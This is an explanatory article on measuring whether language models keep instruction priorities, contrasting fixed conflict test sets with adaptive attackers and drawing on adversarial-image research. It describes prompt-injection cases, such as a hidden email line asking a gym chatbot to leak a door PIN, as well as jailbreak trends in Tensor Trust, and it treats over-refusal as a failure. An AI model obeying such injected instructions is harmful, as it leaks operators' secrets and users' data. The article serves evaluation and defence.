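# Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers in measuring whether language models keep instruction priorities

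## Instruction priorities and the two ways of testing them

A language model in a commercial product takes instructions from several parties. The company that built the model sets limits, the operator (the business that puts the model into its own product) adds rules, and the user makes requests. The web pages, emails and files that the model reads may also contain sentences that look like commands. These instructions usually agree. When they conflict, the model needs an order of precedence, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy.

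Developers mostly measure how reliably a model keeps to the instruction hierarchy by running it through a fixed list of test prompts. People trying to break an operator's rule can read each reply and try something different, and they may have hours to keep trying.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea of the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. A model could give a sentence on a stranger's web page as much authority as the operator's rules. Operating systems handled the same problem by giving programs different privileges, and Wallace and colleagues proposed training a similar ordering into the model. They generated conversations in which instructions of different rank agreed or conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the responses they wanted.

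### Roles and the rule of compatibility

Chat software labels each piece of text with a role before the model reads it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, uses four roles. From highest to lowest priority, they are system, for the model provider's instructions; developer, for the operator's instructions; user, for what the person types; and tool, for what a program returns, such as search results or the text of an email.

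The system prompt is the standing text, normally hidden from the user, in which the provider or the operator instructs the model. Papers differ over which of the two writes it, because the 2024 scheme had no developer role and the operator wrote the system message directly. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, since both outrank the user.

The field also has not settled on a number of priority levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts a layer of "root" rules above every message. At the bottom, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level source delegates some to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document is a target that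 the company's models do not yet fully meet, so tests are needed to measure how well they follow it.

Text in the tool role poses a separate difficulty because the same words can be information in one conversation and an instruction in another. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) describe an assistant whose system prompt forbids it to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. The question is information to report if the user has asked for a summary of new mail, but it becomes a request to act on if the user has asked the assistant to answer new mail. In the second case, the request conflicts with the rule in the system prompt.

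Rank alone does not tell a model what to do, since a model that ignored its users whenever a system prompt existed would be useless. The working rule is that the model follows a lower-priority instruction only where it is compatible with everything above it. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a system message that forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user who asks for it. Suppose, then, that a gym runs a chatbot for its members. The system prompt contains the opening hours, the class timetable and the PIN of the staff door, 4071, which the chatbot must never reveal. (A prudent operator would keep the PIN out of the prompt altogether, but the example has the merit that anyone can check the answer.)

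Guo and colleagues also state the rule formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all replies the model could give, and let $C_i$ be the replies that the $i$-th role would accept, counting down from the top. Then the set of permitted replies shrinks role by role:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

The gym operator's rule forbids any reply that contains the PIN, 4071. When a member asks for the timetable in Spanish, many replies satisfy both the rule and the request, and the model should give one of them. When another member asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should follow the rule rather than the request.

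If a member asks for the timetable in Spanish and the PIN in one message, no permitted reply satisfies the whole message, so the formula, read literally, would reject the harmless request too. Wallace and colleagues take a more sensible approach, classifying each instruction separately as "aligned" or "misaligned". Under their approach, the model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can still do its task, and refuse only if it can't.

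In response to the plain request, "I can't share the PIN, but reception can let you in" would pass, for example. Any reply that gives the number away, such as "The staff door PIN is 4071," fails, even if it is polite or warns the member not to pass the PIN on. The chatbot can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose a member asks it to make up a four-digit number as a sample for a form, and it refuses because the request mentions four digits. The refusal protects no rule and leaves the member without help.

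### Who is on the other side of the conflict

Conflicts between instructions look much alike on the page and differ a good deal in who causes them.

A member who arrives at six in the morning and finds the front entrance locked might ask the chatbot which number opens the side door, unaware that a rule exists. Guo and colleagues call such conflicts inadvertent, and they need not involve secrets. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose user asks for the latest sports news. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes cases in which the operator has banned a word, such as "example", and the user innocently asks for a couple of examples. Such a user may well rephrase the request after a refusal, but is not looking for a weakness.

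A different user, who suspects that the chatbot holds a PIN and wants it, might type an instruction meant to override the operator's. Researchers call this a direct prompt injection. In a jailbreak, which is closely related, the user tries to get material that the model's developer has forbidden everywhere, such as help with a crime. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often contradicts nothing earlier in the conversation, because it targets behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Researchers study the two with many of the same methods and measures, but a model may resist one well and the other poorly.

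The attacker may also be absent from the conversation. Suppose the gym lets its chatbot read and answer email, and an outsider sends a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to include the PIN in its reply. A receptionist then asks the chatbot to deal with the morning's email. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the model should treat the hidden line only as part of the email's text. In a similar case from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to share with colleagues, but the pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them. The model should draft the summary, point out the odd request and send nothing unless the user confirms it.

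An attacker's position also affects what they can learn. A user trying to get the PIN sees every reply in full, while the sender of the email sees only what is sent back to them, which may be nothing.

### Adherence score and attack success rate

A conflict test turns one of these clashes into something a program can mark. McCauley and colleagues, at the security company HiddenLayer, build each test from the messages the model will see, any tools it may use and a pass-or-fail criterion. For the gym's PIN, the criterion can be whether the reply contains the digits 4071. A rule about staying on a permitted topic takes more judgement, so a second language model judges the reply.

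The pass criterion has to depend on the rule being tested. A refusal passes if the rule forbids something, but fails if the rule requires something, such as a disclaimer at the end of every answer. McCauley and colleagues count an empty reply as a failure in all cases. They also run control prompts that contain no conflict and score them separately, which helps to identify a model that passes by refusing every request.

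Even a check as simple as searching for a PIN can miss a leak. In one of the tasks Guo and colleagues publish, only the exact four-digit sequence counts as a leak, so a reply that spelled the number out in words would pass even though it revealed the PIN to the attacker.

The adherence score is the share of conflict tests in which the model keeps the higher-priority instruction. If the gym's chatbot passes 190 tests out of 200, its score is 95%. Papers also call it "robustness" or "compliance", and some use a weighted version. McCauley and colleagues, for instance, first average within families of similar rules, so that a family with many tests does not dominate the score.

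With one attempt at each test, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus the adherence rate, so adherence of 95% means an ASR of 5%. If attackers can try more than once, an ASR means little without a stated denominator.

The same log of attacks can give several correct ASRs, depending on what is counted. Suppose five people each attack four chatbots, the gym's and three others, and each chatbot guards its own PIN. Each person makes ten attempts at each PIN, for a total of 200, and four attempts succeed. One attacker gets the gym's PIN twice and a library's once, and another gets the gym's once. The ASR is then 2% by attempts (4 of 200), 50% by goals (2 of 4 PINs), 40% by attackers (2 of 5 people), and 15% by pairings of a person with a PIN (3 of 20).

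Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) differ on whether it is a proportion of attempts or of goals. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as typically a proportion of attempts. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that the usual figure is a proportion of goals and that the word "attack" in the name misleads people. Their own introduction defines ASR as a fraction of attacks, which they correct in the later discussion.

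Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the version that counts goals. For $n$ goals and up to $k$ attempts at each, it comes to

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl(\text{number of goals with at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}\bigr)$$

The number $k$ is as much a part of the result as the percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing one method's ASR@1 with another's ASR@100 to judging a new treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year survival rate.

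The rate an operator should care about depends on the rule. The gym cannot take back a leaked PIN, and the first person to get it can tell everyone else. The owner therefore needs to know whether anybody will succeed at all, and a 2% success rate per attempt offers little reassurance. If the rule were to keep a cheerful tone, the rate per attempt would be close to what matters, because each lapse spoils only one reply.

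### A fixed list and an attacker who reads the replies

Suppose the gym's owner buys a list of 200 conflict prompts that a testing firm wrote last spring. A program sends each prompt to the chatbot once, searches the replies for 4071 and reports an adherence score of 99%. This list is a fixed, or "static", test set because each prompt stays the same however the chatbot responded to the earlier ones.

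A person who wants the PIN may start with the same message as the first prompt on the list and get the same refusal. But if the chatbot replies that it cannot share the PIN of the staff door, the attacker now knows that there is a PIN and which door it opens, and can use this in the next message. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts prompts from a fixed set, which never adjust to the defence, with an attacker who reads the response and can learn from it where the defence works and where it fails.

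An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt against the deployed defence to revise the next one. The attacker need not be human. The adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) are automatic procedures that need no access to the model's inner workings.

A fixed test set can still contain strong attacks. Guo and colleagues built one of theirs by having an attacking model repeatedly probe a separate version of the model under training, then freezing the prompts it arrived at. These prompts began as adaptive attacks, but they are fixed because they no longer change in response to the model being tested.

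*RAISED* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, treats the two kinds of test as answering different questions. A fixed set shows whether a defence holds against attacks chosen without reference to it, while an adaptive test shows whether it still holds when the attacker can tailor attacks to it. The value of an adaptive test depends on the quality of its attacker. The paper cautions that an automatic search that never scores a success has nothing to learn from, so its failure does not prove that the defence is sound.

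Besides reading the replies, the person outside the gym can come back tomorrow with fifty more attempts, practise on a freely available model, or copy a trick that worked for somebody else. The owner's test doesn't include any of these tactics, or the possibility that the gym notices and changes the system prompt.

There is some reason to expect the 99% score to carry over to adaptive attacks. A model that has properly learned to put the operator's rule first should do so however the user words the request, and a varied list of prompts would then be a fair sample of its behaviour. But the list contains only prompts that somebody had already thought of, and an adaptive attacker can search for one that nobody had. How much can the owner conclude from a high score on a fixed list about how the model will respond to such an attacker?

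## What a fixed conflict test set measures

To interpret a score, the gym's owner needs to know where the prompts came from and how the testers turned the replies into a percentage. IH-Benchmark, the conflict test set that McCauley and colleagues presented in July 2026, shows the whole process.

### From a rule to a score

Testers begin by choosing rules. McCauley and colleagues sorted the demands a higher-priority party might make into seven categories, including limits on disclosure, limits on topic, format requirements and restrictions on tool use. Within these categories they defined 48 "constraint families". One family forbids the model to use a certain word. Once the testers pick the word, they have a concrete rule to put in a system prompt.

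Then they write an instruction that conflicts with the rule. In 20 of the families, the user makes the conflicting request. In the other 28, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and the conflicting instruction is in the text that a tool returns.

A program generates many prompts from each idea. For example, an injected instruction to answer in a different language can appear in an email, a calendar entry, a file or a web page. The system prompt can contain no warning about such text, a short warning or a long one. The user's harmless request has two possible wordings, and the injection has four styles of presentation. One idea therefore produces 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 96 prompts. The full set has 2,323 conflict scenarios (499 between system and user and 1,824 between user and tool), plus 365 controls without a conflict.

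The prompts do not change after this point. In some scenarios the model works inside a simulated shop, code repository or health helpdesk and chooses its own tool calls, so two models may take different steps in the same task. But the planted instruction is the same for both, and every task has a single user turn, with no second try after a refusal.

McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations (a model together with a setting for how much it reasons) through the whole set five times. A program alone graded most of the 2,688 scenarios, which include controls. Grading for the other 1,103 could also use a model judge. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched human labels on all 300 replies the researchers compared. They also checked that models in the simulations had opened the document with the injection, since a model that never reads an instruction has not resisted it. The models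 had made the necessary tool call in 98.3% of cases.

The last step is the weighted average, which can give a small family of prompts disproportionate weight. Family averages count equally within a category, categories within a track (system against user, or user against tool), and the two tracks within the overall score. The family closest to the gym's PIN rule, which forbids disclosing sensitive customer data, has 15 prompts. They make up under 1% of the conflict scenarios but account for about 4% of the overall score.

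Overall scores ranged from 32.9%, for Qwen 3 235B-A22B, to 97.8%, for GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The mean across all 32 configurations was 84.6% for conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and 69.6% for conflicts between the user and a tool's output. A model's overall score can obscure large differences between types of conflict. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the user challenged the system prompt, but 61.2% when a tool's output challenged the user. GLM 5 resisted 91.8% of injections that called for unauthorised actions, but only 38.0% of those meant to change the format of its answer.

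### Other places to get prompts

Templates are one of several sources of conflicts. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts existing language tasks. For example, a system message might tell the model to extract the verbs from a text, while the user tells it to translate the text into Spanish. The set has 3,538 examples across nine tasks, and a program grades all of them, which makes the results easy to reproduce.

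Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model did the tasks when there was no hierarchy to respect, by merging compatible instructions into one user message. GPT-4o fell from 91.9% in this reference condition to 70.0% under conflict, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. Qwen-2 72B, the best open model under conflict, scored 48%. Without the reference scores, a reader could not tell whether Llama was bad at ranking instructions or bad at the tasks.

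Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the RealGuardrails test set, described in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, from system prompts that people had written for real assistants. They chose 14 of these prompts and wrote 239 test messages by hand, some compatible with the prompts' rules and some not. In one test, the assistant's job is to write sales emails, and the user asks it to email Tim Cook for help with cancelling a TV subscription. The request conflicts with the system prompt but is hardly an attack, and Mu and colleagues deliberately kept attackers' tricks out of the handwritten messages. Another 504 cases use many worked examples of an unrelated task to try to pull the model off its own. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 134.

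*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, used an online game to collect attacks from people who wanted to win. Each player guarded a bank account with a prompt that told a model to say "access granted" only to someone who entered the right code. Other players could see neither the prompt nor the code, but they could read the model's reply and try again. By the time of the paper, players had submitted 563,349 attacks.

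Toyer and colleagues built two fixed sets from the first 127,000 attacks, all of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo. One set covers hijacking, in which the attacker gets access without the code. For this set, they kept the 1,586 attacks that had worked on at least one account and that players had tried on more than one. They reduced 39,371 distinct defences to 3,839 by removing near-duplicates and keeping only those that let in the rightful owner on at least two of three reference models. Then they paired attacks with defences at random, kept the pairs in which the attack fooled at least two of the reference models, and removed unsuitable pairs by hand, which left 775. A similar procedure for attacks that make the model reveal its code produced 569 pairs.

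Each entry in the test set is a single message, tested against a defence that its writer may never have faced. The test set omits the sequence of failed attempts and corrections that led to the message, though the raw data includes it.

The filtering also affects the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood 18.4% of the hijacking attacks and GPT-4 withstood 84.3%. Toyer and colleagues had picked the attacks partly because they beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the three reference models, and did not use GPT-4 in the selection. The way they chose the pairs therefore explains part of the gap, though GPT-4 may well have been much more robust too.

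### What the average estimates

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model breaks the rule when it receives the prompt $x$. Let $Q$ be the source of the prompts, whether that is a set of templates, a game or one person's imagination. If the prompts on the list are a fair sample from $Q$, then the share of failures is an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\,f(x)\,]$$

which is the average failure rate over all the prompts that the same source might have produced. (With unequal weights, as in IH-Benchmark, it is a weighted average, but the point is the same.)

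The estimate changes with the source of the prompts, even for the same models and rules. On 99 direct requests to break a system rule, the mean score in IH-Benchmark was 78.3% when the system prompt simply stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. On the tool track, the mean was 75.4% for instructions added plainly to the end of a document and 64.0% for the most elaborate of the four presentations. Each score is a rate for one kind of prompt, so none of them is the model's real adherence.

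An attacker has no reason to draw prompts from $Q$. The attacker is looking for a prompt with a high $f(x)$, and a perfect attacker would reach the maximum of $f(x)$ over all possible prompts. That maximum can be close to one even when the average over $Q$ is close to zero.

Failures bunch together. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave several models the same safety prompts three times each. The mean failure rate was about 14.4%, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times. An attacker would want to find that group, but the average failure rate doesn't identify it.

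### A perfect score and the rule of three

A perfect score on a test set still leaves some uncertainty about how often the model fails, just as a run of successful operations leaves some uncertainty about the risk of complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

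The derivation is short. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

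A model that passed all 2,323 conflict scenarios in IH-Benchmark would therefore have a bound of 3/2,323, or 0.13%, on its failure rate, which is about one failure in 774 prompts. None of the 32 configurations passed them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did have no failures on the 1,824 tool conflicts in any of the five runs, so their bound for tool conflicts is 3/1,824, or 0.16%.

That figure is too low because the 1,824 scenarios are not independent. They come from 28 families, and a model that resists one injected order to switch language will probably resist most of the other 95. If a model always passed or failed every scenario in a family together, there would be only 28 independent tests and the bound would be about 10%. The right number lies between 0.16% and 10%, and running the same prompts five times does little to narrow that range.

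The gym's owner is worse off still, since only 15 prompts in the set resemble the PIN rule. A clean run on 15 independent tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. (The shortcut $3/n$ is slightly off for so few tests, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

More prompts would improve all these numbers but would not help with an opponent. Suppose a tester could write a million different messages to the gym's chatbot, and 100 of them make it reveal the PIN every time. A random message then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. A test of 2,323 random messages has a 79% chance of missing all 100. If it does, the chatbot gets a perfect score and the owner learns, correctly, that random messages rarely succeed. But a member who has found one of the 100 gets the PIN at every attempt.

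The rule of three still holds here, because it bounds the failure rate only on prompts from the source the testers sampled, and the member's message came from a different source. The bound doesn't measure how hard it is to find one of the 100. Testers can investigate that only by having somebody try to find one.

### How test sets age

A fixed test set is most informative when it is new. Once researchers publish it, the prompts are on the web, where developers collect training text, and some will end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers may also train on similar material on purpose. Mu and colleagues released training data built on 1,850 system prompts from the same two websites as their 14 test prompts. They kept the 14 out of the training data, but a model trained on the 1,850 has still practiced much the same kind of task.

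It is hard to tell from a higher score how much of the gain comes from practice on similar tasks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their training tasks resemble those in Tensor Trust. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score on Tensor Trust rose from 0.86 to 0.94 with the rule in the system message, and from 0.76 to 0.91 with the rule in the developer message. Its score also rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on the handwritten part of RealGuardrails, which is much less like the training tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute gains of that sort almost entirely to generalisation. They are probably right that the model improved, but the Tensor Trust scores alone could not have shown it.

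Attackers also change their methods. In the first weeks of Tensor Trust, most players simply ordered the model to give them access. They later took up a particular role-play, and by the ninth week many had switched to a rare string of characters that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. A test set fixed in the third week would have measured resistance to methods that players soon abandoned.

Scores on a fixed test eventually reach the maximum, which researchers call saturation. GPT-5-Mini scored 0.44 on OpenAI's internal fixed test of prompt injection, and 1.00 after the training by Guo and colleagues. The test could then no longer measure further improvement or distinguish between two models that both passed everything. Part of IH-Benchmark is already saturated, as the two Claude models got full marks on the tool track. The system-against-user track can still measure improvement, as the same two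 models scored 90.2% and 93.1% there.

### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed sets are still useful because they are cheap to run and give stable results. One pass through IH-Benchmark cost McCauley and colleagues about $3 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and $16 for GPT 5.4, so an operator could afford to repeat it after every change to a system prompt. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the overall score was at most 2.5 percentage points for every configuration.

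Fixed sets also allow fair comparison. When 32 configurations answer identical prompts, a gap between two of them cannot be due to one having faced a cleverer or more patient attacker. Adaptive tests make comparison somewhat less fair because the attacks on each model depend on its own replies.

The same property makes a fixed set good at catching regressions, where something that used to work no longer does. McCauley and colleagues compared system prompts that firmly stated a rule with prompts that also dictated the exact refusal to give. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88.6% with the first kind and 41.1% with the second. Because a reply to the second kind could also fail for using the wrong words, the drop does not prove that the model broke the original rule more often. An operator who needs those exact words would still want to find the problem before customers do, and even a saturated set can reveal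 it.

If a prompt on a fixed list gets the PIN out of the gym's chatbot, an attacker can send the same prompt. A low score is therefore a good reason to worry about determined attackers, but a high score is weak evidence that the chatbot will resist them.

Many conflicts arise when a user runs into a rule by accident. Such a user is not searching for the maximum of $f(x)$, so the average is the right thing to measure, provided that the test prompts resemble what these users type. It is worth measuring because innocent-looking requests are no easier for models than direct challenges. In IH-Benchmark, the models kept the system's rule against 85.8% of direct challenges and 83.1% of indirect requests. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 kept it against 96.3% and 86.3%, respectively.

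Fixed test sets can differ from deployment in ways that affect the results. McCauley and colleagues say that their categories do not reflect how often incidents happen in deployment, and most of their system-against-user tests examine one rule at a time. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in the real system prompts they collected. In a separate experiment, they added up to 20 rules to a system prompt, and the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero, even with no conflict and no attacker. The gym's owner would do better to run the 200 prompts against the chatbot's full system prompt than against the PIN rule alone, and to add some questions that members have really asked.

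## What research on adversarial images taught about fixed attacks

Image recognition researchers encountered the problem with fixed tests years before anyone wrote conflict tests for chatbots. Researchers repeatedly proposed defences and reported high scores against known attacks, only for others to break those defences later. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 re-examined 32 such defences and circumvented 30 of them, at least in part.

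### Small changes and worst cases

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit the alteration, and a common limit is that each pixel's brightness can change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes that small don't affect which class is correct.

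The usual measure of a classifier's errors is an average over ordinary pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a measure that gives an attacker the first move:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]}_{\text{average case}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]}_{\text{worst case}}$$

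$x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct class and $\theta$ the network's internal settings. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$ to the picture. The right-hand formula averages over pictures, but for each picture it uses only the loss from the most damaging change. For a chatbot, the corresponding quantities are the mean of $f(x)$ over a list of prompts and its maximum over everything a user could type.

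A network's accuracy can be much lower on images altered by an attack than on the original images. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack had altered the same digits.

Attacks on images use the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights.

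A system's worst-case behavior can matter even when nobody is attacking it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a capable adversary has tried hard to make a system fail and could not, chance probably won't make it fail either.

### A run of broken defences

Some early defences tried to detect adversarial pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these methods. One method trained the network to put altered pictures in an extra "adversarial" class. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the network with the extra class, they succeeded every time, and the changes to the pictures had to be only about 10% larger.

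Another method relied on a statistical signature that adversarial digits seemed to share. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the edges of the pictures, which are blank in nearly all clean digits but which the usual attacks had marked faintly. The signature was specific to those attacks, and an attack that didn't produce it went undetected. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

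A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven worked by making the gradient unreliable. Images that fooled the network still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Thermometer encoding was one of the six. It turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attacker learns nothing useful from the gradient. The defence's inventors devised an attack for these stepped values, trained the network against it and measured 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth function when they calculated the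 gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

In the original results, images made to fool a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network had cut it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows less should not do better. When one does, the attack with full access is probably faulty.

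By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. The original accuracy figure was too high in every case, although accuracy did not always fall to zero. For one carefully tested design, it fell from 55% to 37%.

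One of the thirteen defences shows how a sensible test can mislead. It adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the network's scores for the different classes shift suspiciously. A clean picture of a cat should still look like a cat through the noise, while an adversarial one should not. The original evaluation used standard attacks, including one adjusted to cope with noise, and reported that the detector caught 71.4% of the adversarial images.

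Tramèr and colleagues examined what the earlier attacks aimed for. Some pushed the network as hard as possible towards the wrong class, which made it abnormally confident. Others stopped as soon as the answer changed, which left the picture so close to the border between two classes that a little noise changed the answer back. The detector could recognise both. So they instead chose an ordinary picture of another class and altered the original picture until the network's scores for the two matched. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of the results. Once they also averaged over the noise during the search, it caught none. The new attack had the same access to the network and the same limit on changes as the earlier ones.

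Other evaluations failed because the testers stopped too soon. One defence combined several networks trained to differ from one another, and its inventors reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues took larger steps, and accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and making three tries at each picture reduced it to 7%. A second, quite different attack and a few more repeats brought it to zero.

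The 2020 paper also states an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: whatever attack a tester picks, somebody can build a defence that stops that attack and is still weak. The gym's owner could build one in an afternoon by making the chatbot refuse the 200 prompts on the testing firm's list, word for word. The chatbot would then get a perfect adherence score, though the PIN would be no safer from any other prompt.

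### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They argue that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep only a small secret, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

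Suppose the gym adds a filter that withholds any reply containing the door PIN, 4071. The PIN serves as the key. The gym can easily replace it by reprogramming the door, and the test must determine whether anyone can extract it. The filter is part of the design, so the tester should know what it looks for and check whether a reply can reveal the PIN in another form.

A defence that holds against an informed attacker will also hold against an uninformed one, but the reverse does not follow. This is the case for applying the principle even though most gym members have no idea how the chatbot works. Hiding the details also gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner repeated their attack on the extra-class detector without access to the defended network. They trained their own copy on different data, developed the attack there, and still succeeded 98% of the time.

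### Training against the worst case

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, two stood up to the paper's attacks. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues, who developed the better-known of the two, describe it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

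The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst permitted change to each picture, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing network settings so that even those changes do little harm. In practice, an attack alters a batch of training pictures to fool the current network, the trainer adjusts the network to classify them correctly, and the attack runs again on the updated network.

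On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the paper. The same type of network reaches about 95% on clean pictures after ordinary training, so the protection lowers accuracy when there is no attack. A score of 45.8% is far from safe, but it was realistic at a time when many reported figures overstated how well networks resisted attack.

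The protection covers the changes in $S$ and extends only partly beyond them. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a fixed maximum change, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after attackers exceeded that maximum. The attack used in training also has to be strong. When large changes were permitted, networks trained on a quick one-step attack learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to a longer search. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was once the strongest known, because the defence has been tuned to it.

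### How far the comparison with text holds

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field made slow progress even on small changes to images, and has now moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and measure.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for text like the limit of 8 brightness steps for images. An attacker can type anything, so $S$ becomes the set of all possible messages. Papers that allow different kinds of message are hard to compare, and a developer who trains a model on known attacks cannot say exactly which attacks the training covers.

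The missing limit matters less for some rules. Changes to a picture need a limit because a large enough change can make a picture of a cat show something else, but nothing a member types can make it right for the chatbot to reveal the PIN. Rando and colleagues report a similar view among researchers, that resisting jailbreaks may be conceptually the simpler problem because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour, whatever the context.

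Successful attacks are also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues consider language-model judges a weak point. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the chatbot may fool the judge as well. A defence that used the judge's own model as a filter would get a perfect score, because it would block every reply the judge flags.

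This objection is strongest for broad aims such as "do no harm" and much weaker for the gym's PIN rule. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand the science work on narrow, well-defined problems. Conflict tests that a program can score fit that description quite well.

Programs find attacks on image classifiers far more reliably than people can by hand, but for years people were better than programs at finding attacks on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the fact that text is made of separate words and a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. GCG, a well-known automatic attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The gap has narrowed now that language models can write and revise attacks, and Nasr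 and colleagues used such searches alongside human attackers to break twelve language-model defences. Even so, the failure of one automatic attack is weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

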